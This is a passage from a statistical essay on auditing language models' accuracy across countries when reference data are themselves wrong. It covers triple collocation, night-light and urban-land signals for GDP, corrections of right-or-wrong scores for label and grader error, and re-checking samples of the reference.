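Lights therefore add almost nothing for 132 of the 167 countries. Even the result for the nine grade E countries is fragile. Chen and Nordhaus use a variance of 0.0045 for the error in lights in their worked calculation for these countries, about a tenth of the 0.046 they use for grade C. With 0.046, the weight on lights would drop from 53% to about 10%. It's hard to see why the error variance would be ten times smaller in Chad and Yemen than in Kenya, and nine countries are very few to estimate a variance from.

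The two teams also give lights very different weights for some of the same countries. Nigeria is in Henderson and colleagues' bad-data group, so lights get a weight of 52%. Chen and Nordhaus grade it C, so lights get 2%. The weights aren't strictly comparable, because Henderson and colleagues' lights-based prediction already lies closer to the average. But much of the difference comes from β, the percentage growth in light when output grows by 1%. Chen and Nordhaus estimate it at 0.25, and Henderson and colleagues at 1.15. Light that hardly responds to output is of little use for detecting errors in output.

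Lights are also least informative where they would be most useful. Chen and Nordhaus divided the world into squares of one degree of latitude by one of longitude and found almost no relation between brightness and output below about $100,000 per square kilometre. Only 189 of 2,270 African squares were above that level. In the centres of the largest cities, the sensors reach their maximum reading and can't register further growth. *Predicting economic activity using atmospheric nitrogen dioxide (NO2) satellite data* lists the same limits, along with inconsistent calibration between satellites, and uses nitrogen dioxide as a different signal.

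An auditor should also check that an error estimate is for the same quantity the question asks about. Errors in GDP growth over 13 years can't stand in for errors in one year's growth, and they are very weak evidence of errors in the level of GDP, let alone in population or maternal mortality.

### Solving for three errors with three sources

A third source removes the need to assume a signal-to-noise ratio. Let the three sources be the model's answer M, the reference R and a second source S, all on the same scale. If their errors are unrelated, the variances of the three differences are

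var(M − R) = σ_M² + σ_R²

var(M − S) = σ_M² + σ_S²

var(R − S) = σ_R² + σ_S²

Now there are three equations and three unknowns. Add the first two and subtract the third. The errors of R and S cancel, which leaves 2σ_M², so

σ_M² = ½ × [var(M − R) + var(M − S) − var(R − S)]

Each source's error variance is half of its two difference variances minus the third. The same rule gives the reference's error:

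σ_R² = ½ × [var(M − R) + var(R − S) − var(M − S)]

Suppose that for a group of poor countries the model's true error is 10%, the reference's is 20% and the second source's is 15%. An auditor doesn't know these numbers, but can observe the three difference variances:

- model and reference: 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05
- model and second source: 0.01 + 0.0225 = 0.0325
- reference and second source: 0.04 + 0.0225 = 0.0625

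The formula gives ½ × (0.05 + 0.0325 − 0.0625) = 0.01 for the model, which is an error of 10% after taking the square root. It gives 0.04 for the reference, or 20%, and 0.0225 for the second source, or 15%. The raw gap between model and reference was 22.4%, so most of it came from the reference.

Geophysicists call this approach triple collocation because it needs three measurements of the same thing at the same place and time. According to *Triple collocation* (Vogelzang and Stoffelen), Stoffelen introduced it in 1998 to check wind measurements from a European satellite against ocean buoys and a weather model. Physicists had already used a similar method, the three-cornered hat, for decades. *How far can the statistical error estimation problem be closed by collocated data?* (Vogel and Ménard, 2023) traces that method to a 1948 paper by Grubbs.

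There is an equivalent form that works country by country. After subtracting each source's average, multiply the model's distance from the reference by its distance from the second source, and average the products:

σ_M² = mean[(M − R) × (M − S)]

If the model's estimate for Chad is far too high, it will probably be above both other sources, and the product will be large and positive. If only the reference is wrong, the model will be far from the reference but not consistently above or below the second source, so the products will average out to zero.

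Because the formulas use variances, they estimate only the part of the reference error that varies between countries. They leave out bias, such as the undercounts that rebasing revealed in Nigeria, Ghana and Benin. If all the poor countries' figures were 25% too low, the variance of the reference error would be zero.

### Sources on different scales

The difference formula fails if one source is in another unit, as light is. *Exploitation of error correlation in a large analysis validation* (2021) describes the usual extension, which takes one source as the standard and estimates an offset and a multiplier for each of the other two. In terms of covariances, with two other sources A and B, the error variance of the standard R is

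σ_R² = var(R) − cov(R, A) × cov(R, B) / cov(A, B)

The multipliers of A and B each appear once in the numerator and once in the denominator, so they cancel and leave the variance of the truth.

*Measuring Economic Growth with a Fully Identified Three-Signal Model* (Civelli, Gaduh and Yousuf, 2024) applies this to economic growth. Its third signal is the growth of urban land, which the European Space Agency maps from satellite images. This signal adds two unknowns (its multiplier and its error variance) and three equations (its own variance and its covariances with official growth and with lights). The model then has six equations for six unknowns, so nobody has to guess φ.

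For the whole sample of countries from 1995 to 2019, Civelli and colleagues report a covariance of 0.17 between official growth and lights, 0.08 between official growth and urban land, and 0.09 between lights and urban land. The variance of true growth is therefore 0.17 × 0.08 / 0.09 ≈ 0.15. Since official growth has a variance of 0.19, its error variance is about 0.04. They then split the countries at a score of 50 out of 100 on an older World Bank measure of statistical capacity:

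| Sample | Variance of official growth | Share that is real (φ) | Weight on official growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All countries | 0.19 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| High-quality statistics | 0.16 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Low-quality statistics | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| African countries | 0.09 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| US counties | 0.12 | 0.81 | 0.70 |

The estimate of 0.94 for high-quality countries is close to the 0.9 that Henderson and colleagues assumed for their good-data group. The estimate for low-quality countries is much lower than theirs and implies that official growth there is typically off by about 2 percentage points a year, compared with about 0.4 in high-quality countries.

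There are two reasons to be careful with the split. First, Civelli and colleagues keep the other covariances the same for both groups, so only the variance of official growth differs between them, and this method, too, counts unusually varied true growth as error. Second, the 20 to 25 countries below the cut-off include Iraq, Angola and Equatorial Guinea, where wars or oil booms probably made true growth very uneven. Henderson and colleagues left out Equatorial Guinea because nearly all of its light comes from gas flares.

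The errors of lights and urban land may also be related. Civelli and colleagues argue that they aren't, because the data come from different satellites and technologies. That makes shared instrument error unlikely, but both signals will still understate growth in a country whose farms boom while its cities stagnate. If 0.02 of the 0.09 covariance between lights and urban land came from such shared error, the variance of true growth would be 0.17 × 0.08 / 0.07 ≈ 0.19. That equals the variance of official growth, so the estimated error in official GDP would fall to about zero.

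An auditor should estimate a multiplier for lights, because their unit is arbitrary, but not for a language model that answers in dollars or percentages. If the model's answers for every country are too close to a typical value, that is a model error, and estimating a multiplier would remove it from the score. The auditor should put all sources into the same unit and year, take logarithms if errors are roughly proportional to size, and use the difference formula for the model.

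### Few countries per group

The formula subtracts one noisy estimate from the sum of two others, so it needs many countries. Zwieback, Scipal and colleagues (2012), in *Structural and statistical properties of the collocation technique for error characterization*, derive how far the result can stray by chance. If all errors are bell-shaped and unrelated, the estimate of σ_M² from N countries has a variance of

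(2σ_M⁴ + σ_M²σ_R² + σ_M²σ_S² + σ_R²σ_S²) / N

In the poor-country example, the bracket is 0.001725. About half of that comes from the last term, which doesn't involve the model, so bad sources make the model's error harder to estimate even when the model is good.

With 25 countries, roughly as many as the World Bank classes as low-income, the standard error of σ_M² is 0.0083. The estimate is 0.01, so its 95% confidence interval runs from below zero to 0.026. The model's RMS error could therefore be anywhere from zero to 16%. About one audit in nine would produce a negative variance estimate by chance.

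| Group | Countries | Reference and second-source errors | 95% interval for a true model error of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 25 | 20% and 15% | 0% to 16% |
| Poor | 100 | 20% and 15% | 4% to 13% |
| Rich | 60 | 2% and 2% | 8% to 12% |

Narrowing the interval for the poor group to about 8–12% would take more than 400 countries, twice as many as exist.

Adding years of data doesn't help much, because an outdated census causes the same error every year until the next one. Adding indicators helps more if they all use the same scale, but a bad census can affect several indicators at once. Pooling countries by data-quality rating often gives a better estimate of the reference's error than pooling them by income, because countries with the same rating are more alike in that error.

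The variance formula also assumes that errors are similar in size across countries and have no extreme outliers, which is doubtful for national statistics. A bootstrap avoids the assumption of bell-shaped errors. The auditor draws countries at random with replacement, keeps all of a country's indicators together, recalculates σ_M² for both subgroups and the difference between them, and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. With 25 countries even this interval is rough, because one extreme country can dominate many draws.

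Negative variance estimates should stay in the calculation, because raising them to zero would push the average estimate upwards. An estimate further below zero than chance explains is a sign that two of the sources share errors.

### What happens when the model has learned the reference

Vogel and Ménard work out how many error statistics can be estimated from a given number of sources. Three sources have three error variances and three error covariances, one for each pair, but these six unknowns must be estimated from only the variances of the three pairwise differences. Triple collocation solves for the error variances by assuming that all three covariances are zero, which Vogel and Ménard describe as the method's most critical assumption.

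A language model is likely to violate the assumption that the sources' errors are uncorrelated. In the earlier example of poor countries, the true errors are 10% for the model, 20% for the reference and 15% for the third source. The model's and the reference's errors could have a covariance of 0.01 without the model copying the reference wholesale. If a quarter of the reference's error carries over into the model's answer, and the model adds unrelated error of 8.7%, the model's total error is still 10% and the covariance is 0.01.

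The variance of the difference between model and reference falls by twice the covariance, from 0.05 to 0.03. The variances of the other two differences stay at 0.0325 and 0.0625. The formula now gives ½ × (0.03 + 0.0325 − 0.0625) = 0 for the model's error variance.

| Source | True error | Estimate if errors are unrelated | Estimate if model and reference share error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 10% | 10% | 0% |
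| Reference | 20% | 20% | 17.3% |
| Second source | 15% | 15% | 18.0% |

The model looks perfect, and the second source, the only one that shares no errors, looks like the worst of the three. In general, a positive covariance between the errors of two sources lowers both of their estimated error variances and raises the third source's by the same amount.

If the model's error is also 10% for rich countries and no errors are shared there, the audit would report 10% for rich countries and 0% for poor ones. The model would be equally accurate for both groups, but the raw gaps of 10.2% and 17.3% would make it look worse for poor countries, and the corrected figures would make it look better for them.

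In the extreme case where a model copies the reference exactly, both would appear to have no error, and the formula would attribute every disagreement to the second source. Zwieback and colleagues point out that five perfect instruments and five instruments with identical errors produce the same data, so adding more sources of the same kind wouldn't reveal the problem.

This has practical consequences in meteorology. *Distilling deep optical flow stereo methods to retrieve dense three-dimensional wind fields* compares two satellite methods with weather balloons. Both satellite methods track the same clouds and moisture, so they share some error. The balloons' estimated error was 3.7 to 4.9 metres per second, well above the instruments' own error, and the researchers think part of it comes from the satellites. The apparent error of ERA5, the reconstruction they left out, "collapses toward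 zero", as does the language model's in the table.

They could still rank the two satellite methods, since the shared error lowers both estimates by the same amount. Similarly, an auditor could compare two language models that share errors with each other but not with the other source. The auditor could not rely on this to compare rich and poor countries, because the shared error would have to be equally large in both groups, and it is probably larger where official figures are worse.

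### When a language model can be one of the three sources

A language model can stand in the formula only if its errors are unrelated to those of both other sources. Three conditions make this reasonably likely:

- **The model could not have learned the figures.** Both sources came out after its training text ended, or nobody has published them, and the model has no web search during the test.
- **The new figures do not repeat old errors.** A new release based on an old census can carry over mistakes that the model learned from earlier editions. A new census or a new survey is safer.
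- **Neither source is a modelled estimate.** Such an estimate and a language model's guess tend to miss the same unusual countries.

Most published country statistics fail at least one of these conditions. The auditor can then leave the model out, estimate the reference's error from three outside sources, and subtract that estimate from the squared gap between model and reference to get the model's error. This still assumes that the model and the reference don't share errors, but a violation is easier to notice. In the example, the reference's error variance is 0.04 and the squared gap is 0.03, which leaves −0.01 for the model. A variance can't be negative, so the auditor can tell that the model shares errors with the reference, whereas the three-source formula gave a plausible-looking zero.

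With a fourth source, the auditor can estimate the shared error. By Vogel and Ménard's count, four sources yield six pairwise differences, enough to estimate the four error variances and two of the six error covariances if the other four covariances are assumed to be zero. A suitable set for an audit is the model, the reference R, the second source S and a further source Q that the model can't have learned. The errors of R, S and Q must be unrelated to one another, but the model's error may be related to those of both R and S.

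Suppose Q is an unpublished survey with an error of 10%. Applying the usual formula to the three outside sources gives Q an error variance of ½ × (0.05 + 0.0325 − 0.0625) = 0.01. The variance of the difference between the model and Q is 0.02. Subtracting Q's 0.01 leaves an error variance of 0.01 for the model, which matches its true error of 10%. The variance of the difference between the model and the reference is 0.03, so their shared error is ½ × (0.01 + 0.04 − 0.03) = 0.01.

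It is hard to find three outside sources with unrelated errors, since databases copy one another and surveys can rely on the same outdated census. Vogelzang and Stoffelen suggest that few people used triple collocation in its early years, even for winds and waves, perhaps because it needs three independent systems. An auditor who can pay for new data should therefore spend the money on Q. It doesn't have to cover every country, but it should have its own sample and interviewers, and its results should stay unpublished until the models have answered.

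## Correcting right-or-wrong scores for known label error

Many audits mark each answer only as right or wrong by comparing it with a reference label, such as "yes" or "Nairobi". The label is itself either right or wrong, so we measure reference error as e, the share of labels in each subgroup that are wrong. An auditor can estimate e by re-checking a sample of labels or by comparing several sources. A short formula then converts the measured score into the model's true accuracy, provided that the model's mistakes are unrelated to the errors in the labels.

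### Yes/no questions

Suppose the model answers a yes/no question correctly with probability a, and the label is wrong with probability e. The answer matches the label if both are right or if both are wrong, because two wrong answers to a yes/no question must be the same answer. If the two kinds of mistake are unrelated, the measured score m is

m = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

Suppose a model is right 90% of the time for both rich and poor countries, but 2% of the labels are wrong for rich countries and 15% are wrong for poor ones. The model scores 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 88.4% on rich countries and 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 78.0% on poor ones. The 10.4-point gap comes entirely from the label errors.

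Label error pulls every score towards 50%. If 15% of the labels are wrong, a perfect model scores 85%, a coin flip scores 50%, and a model that is right only 30% of the time scores 36%. If both groups have the same label error rate e, the measured disparity is the true disparity multiplied by 1 − 2e, so at 15% error a true difference of 20 points appears as 14. Unequal label error can also hide a disparity. A model that is right 80% of the time for rich countries and 91% for poor ones would score about 79% on both in this example.

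Solving the formula for a gives the correction:

a = (m − e) / (1 − 2e)

For rich countries this is (0.884 − 0.02) / 0.96 = 90%, and for poor ones (0.78 − 0.15) / 0.70 = 90%.

Epidemiologists have long used a more general version to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Rogan and Gladen published it in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), which warns that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of the share of people with the disease. In an audit, being right takes the place of having the disease, and the marking takes the place of the test:

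a = (m + q₀ − 1) / (q₁ + q₀ − 1)

Here q₁ is the probability that a correct answer gets marked right (the sensitivity of the marking), and q₀ is the probability that a wrong answer gets marked wrong (its specificity). For yes/no questions both equal 1 − e, which gives the formula above.

The general version also covers grader mistakes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues apply it to language models that grade other models' answers in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). Their example is a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. This judge overstates any accuracy below 75% and understates any above it. If a model were right 90% of the time for one subgroup and 50% for another, the judge would score it at 84% and 60%, shrinking the gap from 40 points to 24.

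### What the correction costs in precision

Dividing by 1 − 2e scales up the sampling noise along with the score. The table assumes a true accuracy of 90%, 500 questions in the subgroup and an exactly known e.

| Label error e | Measured score | 95% interval around the corrected 90% | Questions needed to match 500 with perfect labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.0% | ± 2.6 points | 500 |
| 2% | 88.4% | ± 2.9 | 620 |
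| 15% | 78.0% | ± 5.2 | 1,950 |
| 30% | 66.0% | ± 10.4 | 7,800 |
| 40% | 58.0% | ± 21.6 | 33,800 |
| 45% | 54.0% | ± 43.7 | 138,000 |

When the label error rate e is 50%, every model scores 50% and the correction divides by zero. Adding more questions does not help, because the labels contain no information.

In practice the auditor doesn't know e exactly either. Suppose someone has re-checked 100 labels in each group and found 2 wrong for rich countries and 15 wrong for poor ones. The interval for the poor countries then widens from ± 5.2 to ± 9.5 points. The measured disparity of 10.4 ± 4.6 points looked well established, but the corrected disparity is 0 ± 10, which is consistent with a model that is equally good for both groups or 10 points worse for either.

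*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, by Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, gives a medical example of the same problem. In a survey in East Africa, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. A separate validation study put the test's sensitivity at 94.1% and its specificity at 96.9%. Correcting for these error rates lowers the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four-fifths of the variance comes from uncertainty in the specificity, which was estimated from only 32 uninfected people, one of whom tested positive.

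The correction has also produced imprecise or impossible estimates in recent audits of language models. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), an automatic scorer gave a difference of 11.3 points between two experimental conditions. Correcting each condition for the scorer's error rates in that condition reduced the difference to 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7, which is too wide to support a headline claim. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) tried the correction on one film catalogue where the specificity estimate was based on three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

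As Edwards and colleagues explain, a corrected result below 0% or above 100% means that no true rate could have produced the measured rate with the assumed error rates. For example, if 15% of yes/no labels are wrong and a model scores 92% against them, the formula gives 110%. Sampling noise might explain this in a small subgroup. In a large one, either the estimate of e is too high or the model repeats some of the wrong labels.

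### Open-ended and multiple-choice questions

If a question has many possible answers, a wrong answer will rarely match a wrong label. A model that wrongly answers "Kampala" gets no credit from a label that wrongly reads "Dodoma". The second term of the formula almost disappears, and label error can only lower the score:

m ≈ a(1 − e), so a ≈ m / (1 − e)

With four options, a wrong answer matches a wrong label about a third of the time if wrong choices are spread evenly.

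| Question type | Chance that a wrong answer matches a wrong label | Score of a 90% model, e = 2% | Score of a 90% model, e = 15% | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 1 | 88.4% | 78.0% | (m − e) / (1 − 2e) |
| Four options | 1/3 | 88.3% | 77.0% | (m − e/3) / (1 − 4e/3) |
| Open-ended | about 0 | 88.2% | 76.5% | m / (1 − e) |

The scores are nearly the same, but their precision differs. An open-ended audit can remain usable with far worse labels, because at e = 50% the correction only doubles the score and its noise.

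*Mind the Gap... or Not?* (Peter, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) reports errors in MGSM, a mathematics benchmark of 250 school problems in English and ten translations. GPT-5 first scored 97.6% in English and 80.0% in French. Some translations had changed the problem. In German, for instance, a discount on every second glass had become a discount on each additional glass, so the answer key no longer fitted the question. The marking program also misread numbers written in the French style, such as 2.000 for two thousand. After repairs to the questions and the program, GPT-5 scored 99.6% in English and 98.4% in French, reducing the gap from 17.6 points to 1.2.

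We can use the open-ended formula to estimate the marking error from these scores. If the repaired scores are right, the original marking failed about 2% of GPT-5's correct answers in English and 19% in French. But these rates depend on the model. DeepSeek R1's French score rose only from 90.8% to 98.4%, which implies a marking error of 8%. Correcting its original score with GPT-5's 19% would give an accuracy of 112%. Part of the error presumably came from how each model writes its numbers, so an auditor should measure marking errors on the answers of the model being audited.

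The repaired scores may be slightly too high because Peter and colleagues looked for faulty questions mainly among those that most strong models got wrong, then rewrote them until models could solve them. They found one mistranslation, "Thursday" for "Tuesday", only by reading the question, since most models had guessed the intended meaning. Even after the repairs, the small open model GPT OSS 20B scored 81.2% in Swahili and 99.6% in English.

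Translation errors distort comparisons between models less than comparisons between languages. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that they mainly shift all scores without changing the ranking of systems, which makes sense because every system answers the same faulty questions. This reasoning doesn't apply to comparisons between languages, because the errors can differ from one language to another.

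### When a tolerance turns numeric noise into label error

Auditors often turn numeric answers into right-or-wrong scores by accepting anything within, say, 5% of the reference. This method can mark most correct answers wrong even when the reference is only somewhat inaccurate.

Suppose the reference's errors are normally distributed around zero. If their RMS size is 2%, the 5% tolerance extends 2.5 standard deviations on each side, and a perfect model scores 99%. If their RMS size is 20%, the tolerance extends only a quarter of a standard deviation on each side, and the same model scores 20%. The next table adds models with errors of their own, also normal and unrelated to the reference's.

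| Model's RMS error | Truly within 5% of the true value | Score, reference errs by 2% | Score, reference errs by 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 99% | 20% |
| 5% | 68% | 65% | 19% |
| 10% | 38% | 38% | 18% |
| 20% | 20% | 20% | 14% |

In the last column, a perfect model and one that errs by 10% differ by only two points, so the score for the badly measured group depends mostly on the reference. The gap between groups also grows as models improve, from 6 points for the worst model in the table to 79 for the perfect one.

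The open-ended correction does not work here because it assumes that a wrong answer almost never matches a wrong label, whereas a slightly wrong number often falls close to a slightly wrong reference. If we treat the perfect model's 20% as the label accuracy, the correction gives 18% / 20%, or about 90%, for the model that errs by 10%, but that model is within 5% of the truth only 38% of the time.

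A wider tolerance reduces the problem. If the tolerance is twice the reference's RMS error, a perfect model passes about 95% of the time. But for a reference with a 20% RMS error, this means accepting answers within 40%, which would also pass about 95% of the answers from a model with a 20% RMS error in the well-measured group. It is usually better to keep the numerical gaps between model and reference, estimate the model's error from their squares, and score answers as right or wrong only where the tolerance is much wider than the reference's error.

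Parikh, Das and Feragen (2025), in *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation*, tested a model that outlines breast tumours on scans. They counted an outline as a success if it overlapped the reference outline by more than 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model's success rate was 8.0 percentage points lower for patients under 40 than for patients over 55 when scored against expert outlines, and 10.6 points lower when scored against machine-made outlines, which were themselves less reliable for younger patients. The gap in average overlap was 40% larger with the machine-made outlines (0.056 against 0.040).

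### False positives and false negatives

A single accuracy figure can hide which mistakes a model makes, so fairness audits often report two error rates. The false negative rate is the share of true "yes" items where the model answers "no", and the false positive rate is the share of true "no" items where it answers "yes". If true "yes" items are rare, label error can distort the false negative rate much more than it distorts accuracy.

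Suppose 20% of items in each group are truly "yes", and the model's false negative and false positive rates are both 10% in each group. In the group with 15% label error, out of every 100 items, 17 of the 20 true "yes" items keep the right label, and 12 of the 80 true "no" items are wrongly labeled "yes". So 12 of the 29 "yes" labels are wrong. The model correctly answers "no" to most of those 12 items, and the audit counts each of those correct answers as a miss.

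| | True rate, both groups | Measured, 2% label error | Measured, 15% label error |
|---|---|---|---|
| False negative rate | 10% | 16% | 43% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% | 13% |

An auditor would conclude that the model misses far more "yes" cases in the second group, though it misses equally many in both.

The correction needs the two label error rates separately. Write v for the chance that a true "no" item has a "yes" label. Then

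true positive rate = [s(1 − v) − d] / (y − v)

where s is the share of items to which the model answers yes, d is the share to which it answers yes although the label says no, and y is the share with a "yes" label. In the example, s is 26%, d is 9.5%, y is 29% and v is 15%, so the result is 12.6 / 14 = 90%. The false negative rate is the remaining 10%. The other label error rate, the chance that a true "yes" item has a "no" label, cancels out here, but it appears in the matching formula for false positives.

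*Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) compares this correction with another on simulated and clinical data. One clinical study checked a cell test for precancerous changes against biopsies, which earlier research had found to detect 74% of true cases and clear 91% of healthy people. The cell test seemed to catch 65% of cases. The formula above raises this to 89%, while the other lowers it to 50%. In simulations where the errors of the test and the reference were unrelated, only the formula above recovered the right values.

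This correction can give values below 0% or above 100% when fewer than 10% or more than 90% of items are truly "yes". Many audit questions concern rare outcomes, so an auditor may have to add "yes" items before the correction becomes usable. Both formulas also failed when the test's errors were related to the reference's errors.

Label errors can also all go in one direction. COMPAS is a score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Researchers test it against records of new arrests, so anyone who reoffends without being arrested is wrongly labeled as not having reoffended. In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) calculate that if Black and white defendants actually reoffended at the same rate, and the labels for Black defendants were correct, about 12% of white defendants reoffended without being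 arrested.

The measured false negative rate for white defendants was 48%, higher than for Black defendants. If COMPAS rated more than 48% of the unnoticed reoffenders as low-risk, the true rate would be even higher. For most ways of dividing these people between high and low risk, the disparities between the two groups were larger than measured. The equal-rates assumption is only a scenario, but it shows how much the corrected error rates depend on which items are mislabeled, not just how many.

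### Equal measured rates can mean unequal true ones

A disparity of zero is no safer than a large one if label quality differs between groups. Wang, Liu and Levy (2021), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, prove this for classifiers, programs that sort items into classes. If a classifier has the same measured true positive rate in two groups, and the same measured false positive rate, then

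difference in true positive rates = |measured true positive rate − measured false positive rate| × difference in label error

where the label error is the share of true "yes" items with a "no" label. A matching formula holds for false positives. If the label error is the same in both groups, the right-hand side is zero, and equal measured rates do mean equal true ones. If it differs, they don't, unless the classifier does no better than chance against the labels.

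With a measured true positive rate of 80%, a measured false positive rate of 20%, and label error rates of 2% and 15%, the difference is 0.6 × 0.13 = 7.8 percentage points.

The theorem rests on an assumption that matters a great deal for audits. Wang and colleagues consider a classifier that learned from the faulty labels and has no other knowledge of the truth. Such a classifier is closer to the labels than to the truth, so its true performance is *worse* than measured. The corrections earlier in this section assume that the model's mistakes are unrelated to the label's, in which case its true performance is *better* than measured. Applying both assumptions to the same audit, with half of all items truly "yes" and labels equally likely to be wrong in either direction, gives opposite answers:

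| Measured true positive rate of 80% in both groups | True rate, 2% label error | True rate, 15% label error |
|---|---|---|
| Model learned only from the faulty labels | 78.8% | 71.0% |
| Model's mistakes unrelated to the label's | 81.3% | 92.9% |

The model is either 8 points worse or 12 points better for the group with bad labels, depending on where it got its knowledge. A language model will often be somewhere in between, since its training text may include both the reference and other sources. An auditor who doesn't know how much of the reference the model has learned can't even tell which group the model is more accurate for.

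The same point holds in the simpler yes/no example, where the score is 78% and 15% of the labels are wrong. Suppose the model gives the wrong answer on half of the mislabelled items. It is wrongly marked right on those items and wrongly marked wrong on the other half, so the errors cancel and its true accuracy is 78%. The correction to 90% then introduces an error of 12 points.

Developers can make a model worse by acting on scores computed from faulty labels. Wang and colleagues trained income classifiers on American census data after adding 30% label error for women only. Forcing the true positive rates of men and women to match on the faulty labels raised the false positive rate for men from 47% to 84% and cut accuracy for men from 80% to 73%.

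### Small groups and what later work adds

Deliberately adding label errors can show how much they change an audit's results. In *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics*, Adebayo and colleagues flipped up to 30% of the test labels at random without changing the trained models. The tasks included predicting people's income, employment and health coverage. The researchers measured calibration error, the gap between a model's predicted probabilities and how often the outcomes occur, for the largest and smallest groups in each dataset. The smallest group's calibration error changed more every time. On income prediction, flipping 10% of labels changed calibration error by at least 20%.

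Adebayo and colleagues attribute this to group size, since a few flipped labels can matter a lot in a small group. Chance variation is indeed larger in small groups. If each label has a 15% chance of being wrong, a group of 50 items will typically have between 5% and 25% wrong labels, and a group of 5,000 between 14% and 16%. But the average effect of random flipping doesn't depend on group size, and several of these datasets have well over 100,000 items. Another possible reason is that the experiments report percentage changes, which are larger for a group whose calibration error was small to begin with. Labels were also flipped at the same rate in all groups, so the experiments are evidence that metrics are sensitive to label error but don't cover the case where one group's labels are worse.

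In *The Fragility of Fairness*, Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) calculated how far several kinds of data fault could move fairness metrics, including labels that poorly represent the outcome of interest. They judged that 69% of the 14 standard fairness datasets they examined have this label problem. Realistic faults could move some metrics so far that they were almost uninformative about fairness. The most robust metric was demographic parity, which needs no labels because it compares how often a model gives each group a positive prediction. The most fragile were measures of predictive parity, which compare how often the model's answers turn out to be right. Audits of factual accuracy are closer to the fragile end because they need an answer key.

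Shared error can also make an unimportant disparity statistically significant. Juni, Feragen and Parikh (2026), in *False Confidence*, tested a model that outlines bones and discs on neck scans. They scored the same 76 outlines against experts' outlines and against those of a second model trained on some of the same expert examples. The average overlap was 0.897 with the experts and 0.973 with the second model. Against the second model's outlines, the largest gap between age groups fell from 2.7 points to 0.6, but the spread of scores within each group also fell to about a quarter. As a result, 11 of 63 statistical tests found a significant difference between groups, compared with none when the experts' outlines were the reference. They recommend reporting the size of a disparity as well as its significance, and distrusting any reference against which a model scores both much higher and much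 more uniformly than it does against experts.

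## Re-checking a sample of the reference in every subgroup

The correction formulas need each subgroup's label error rate, and they give misleading results if the model repeats some of the wrong labels. An auditor can measure both the error rate and how often the model repeats wrong labels by having people check a random sample of the reference in every subgroup against a better source. Checking is slow and expensive, but it replaces most of the assumptions behind the formulas with measurements.

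### The procedure

1. List the items by subgroup and draw the same number at random from each. If an item turns out to be hard to check, record that instead of swapping it for an easier one.
2. Give each item to someone who knows the subject and, for text, speaks the language natively. The checker should never see the model's answer, and ideally looks up the right answer before seeing the reference, because people who have just read a plausible answer tend to accept it.
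3. Have two people check each item and a third settle disagreements, as in the audit plan for *XHotpotQA* (2026), a benchmark of multi-step questions in 24 languages.
4. Record whether a fault changes the correct answer. The same plan separates cosmetic faults from those that affect the score, the reasoning or the label. Only a fault that makes a right answer count as wrong, or a wrong one as right, belongs in the label error rate.
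5. Divide the number of wrong labels by the number checked, separately for each subgroup.
6. Correct each subgroup's score, either with the formulas or with the method described below, which uses the checked answers directly.

The checked sample also shows whether the model repeats the reference's mistakes. Suppose the checkers find 30 wrong yes/no labels among 200. If the model is wrong on 3 of those 30 items and on 25 of the other 170, its mistakes look unrelated to the reference's. If it is wrong on 15 of the 30 instead, it has probably learned some of the wrong labels, and the formulas don't apply.

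### Why checking only the disagreements favours the model

The re-check should include items where the model and the reference agree, as well as the disagreements that lower the model's score. Makers of medical tests used to re-check only the disagreements, a practice called discrepant resolution. If a new test and an older, imperfect one gave different results for a patient, they ran a further test to see which was right.

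The FDA, which regulates drugs and medical devices in the US, tells companies not to calculate a test's accuracy by retesting only the people on whom it disagrees with an older test. In its example, the new and older tests agree on 211 of 220 people, or 95.9%. Retesting the other nine with a perfect test and correcting the older test's results raises the agreement to 99.5%. But both tests are wrong about seven of the 211 people they agree on, and nobody retests those people. The new test is wrong about eight people in all, so its true accuracy is 96.4%.

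The same thing happens with a language model. The table shows three models that all score 78% on 1,000 yes/no questions, of which 15% have a wrong label:

| How the model's mistakes relate to the label's | Score against the reference | Score after re-checking only the disagreements | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 78% | 91.5% | 90% |
| Model repeats half of the wrong labels | 78% | 85.5% | 78% |
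| Model repeats all of the wrong labels | 78% | 78% | 63% |

In the middle row, the model matches 780 labels, but 75 of those labels are wrong, so the model is wrong on those items too. The checkers find 75 more wrong labels among the 220 disagreements and credit the model for them. This raises its score to 855 out of 1,000, which still includes the 75 undeserved points. In general, the score after a check of only the disagreements equals the true accuracy plus the share of items on which the model and the label make the same mistake. The score can therefore be too high but never too low, and it is most inflated for the subgroup whose reference errors the model has learned.

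Re-checking only the cases where the model and the reference disagree can't lower the model's score. The FDA points out that even settling them by coin toss would improve the apparent agreement. For the 220 disagreements here, that would raise the score from 78% to about 89%.

*Jais 3* (2026), by the developers of a family of Arabic language models, describes an audit of Arabic benchmarks that used a version of this shortcut. The developers collected every item that at least one of several strong models got wrong, and had Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol review each one. They removed an item only if all three reviewers found a serious fault, and Arabic speakers looked over a random sample of the removals. The audit removed 3,634 of 69,168 items. The developers acknowledge that the method can't detect faults in items where every selected model's answer matched the reference.

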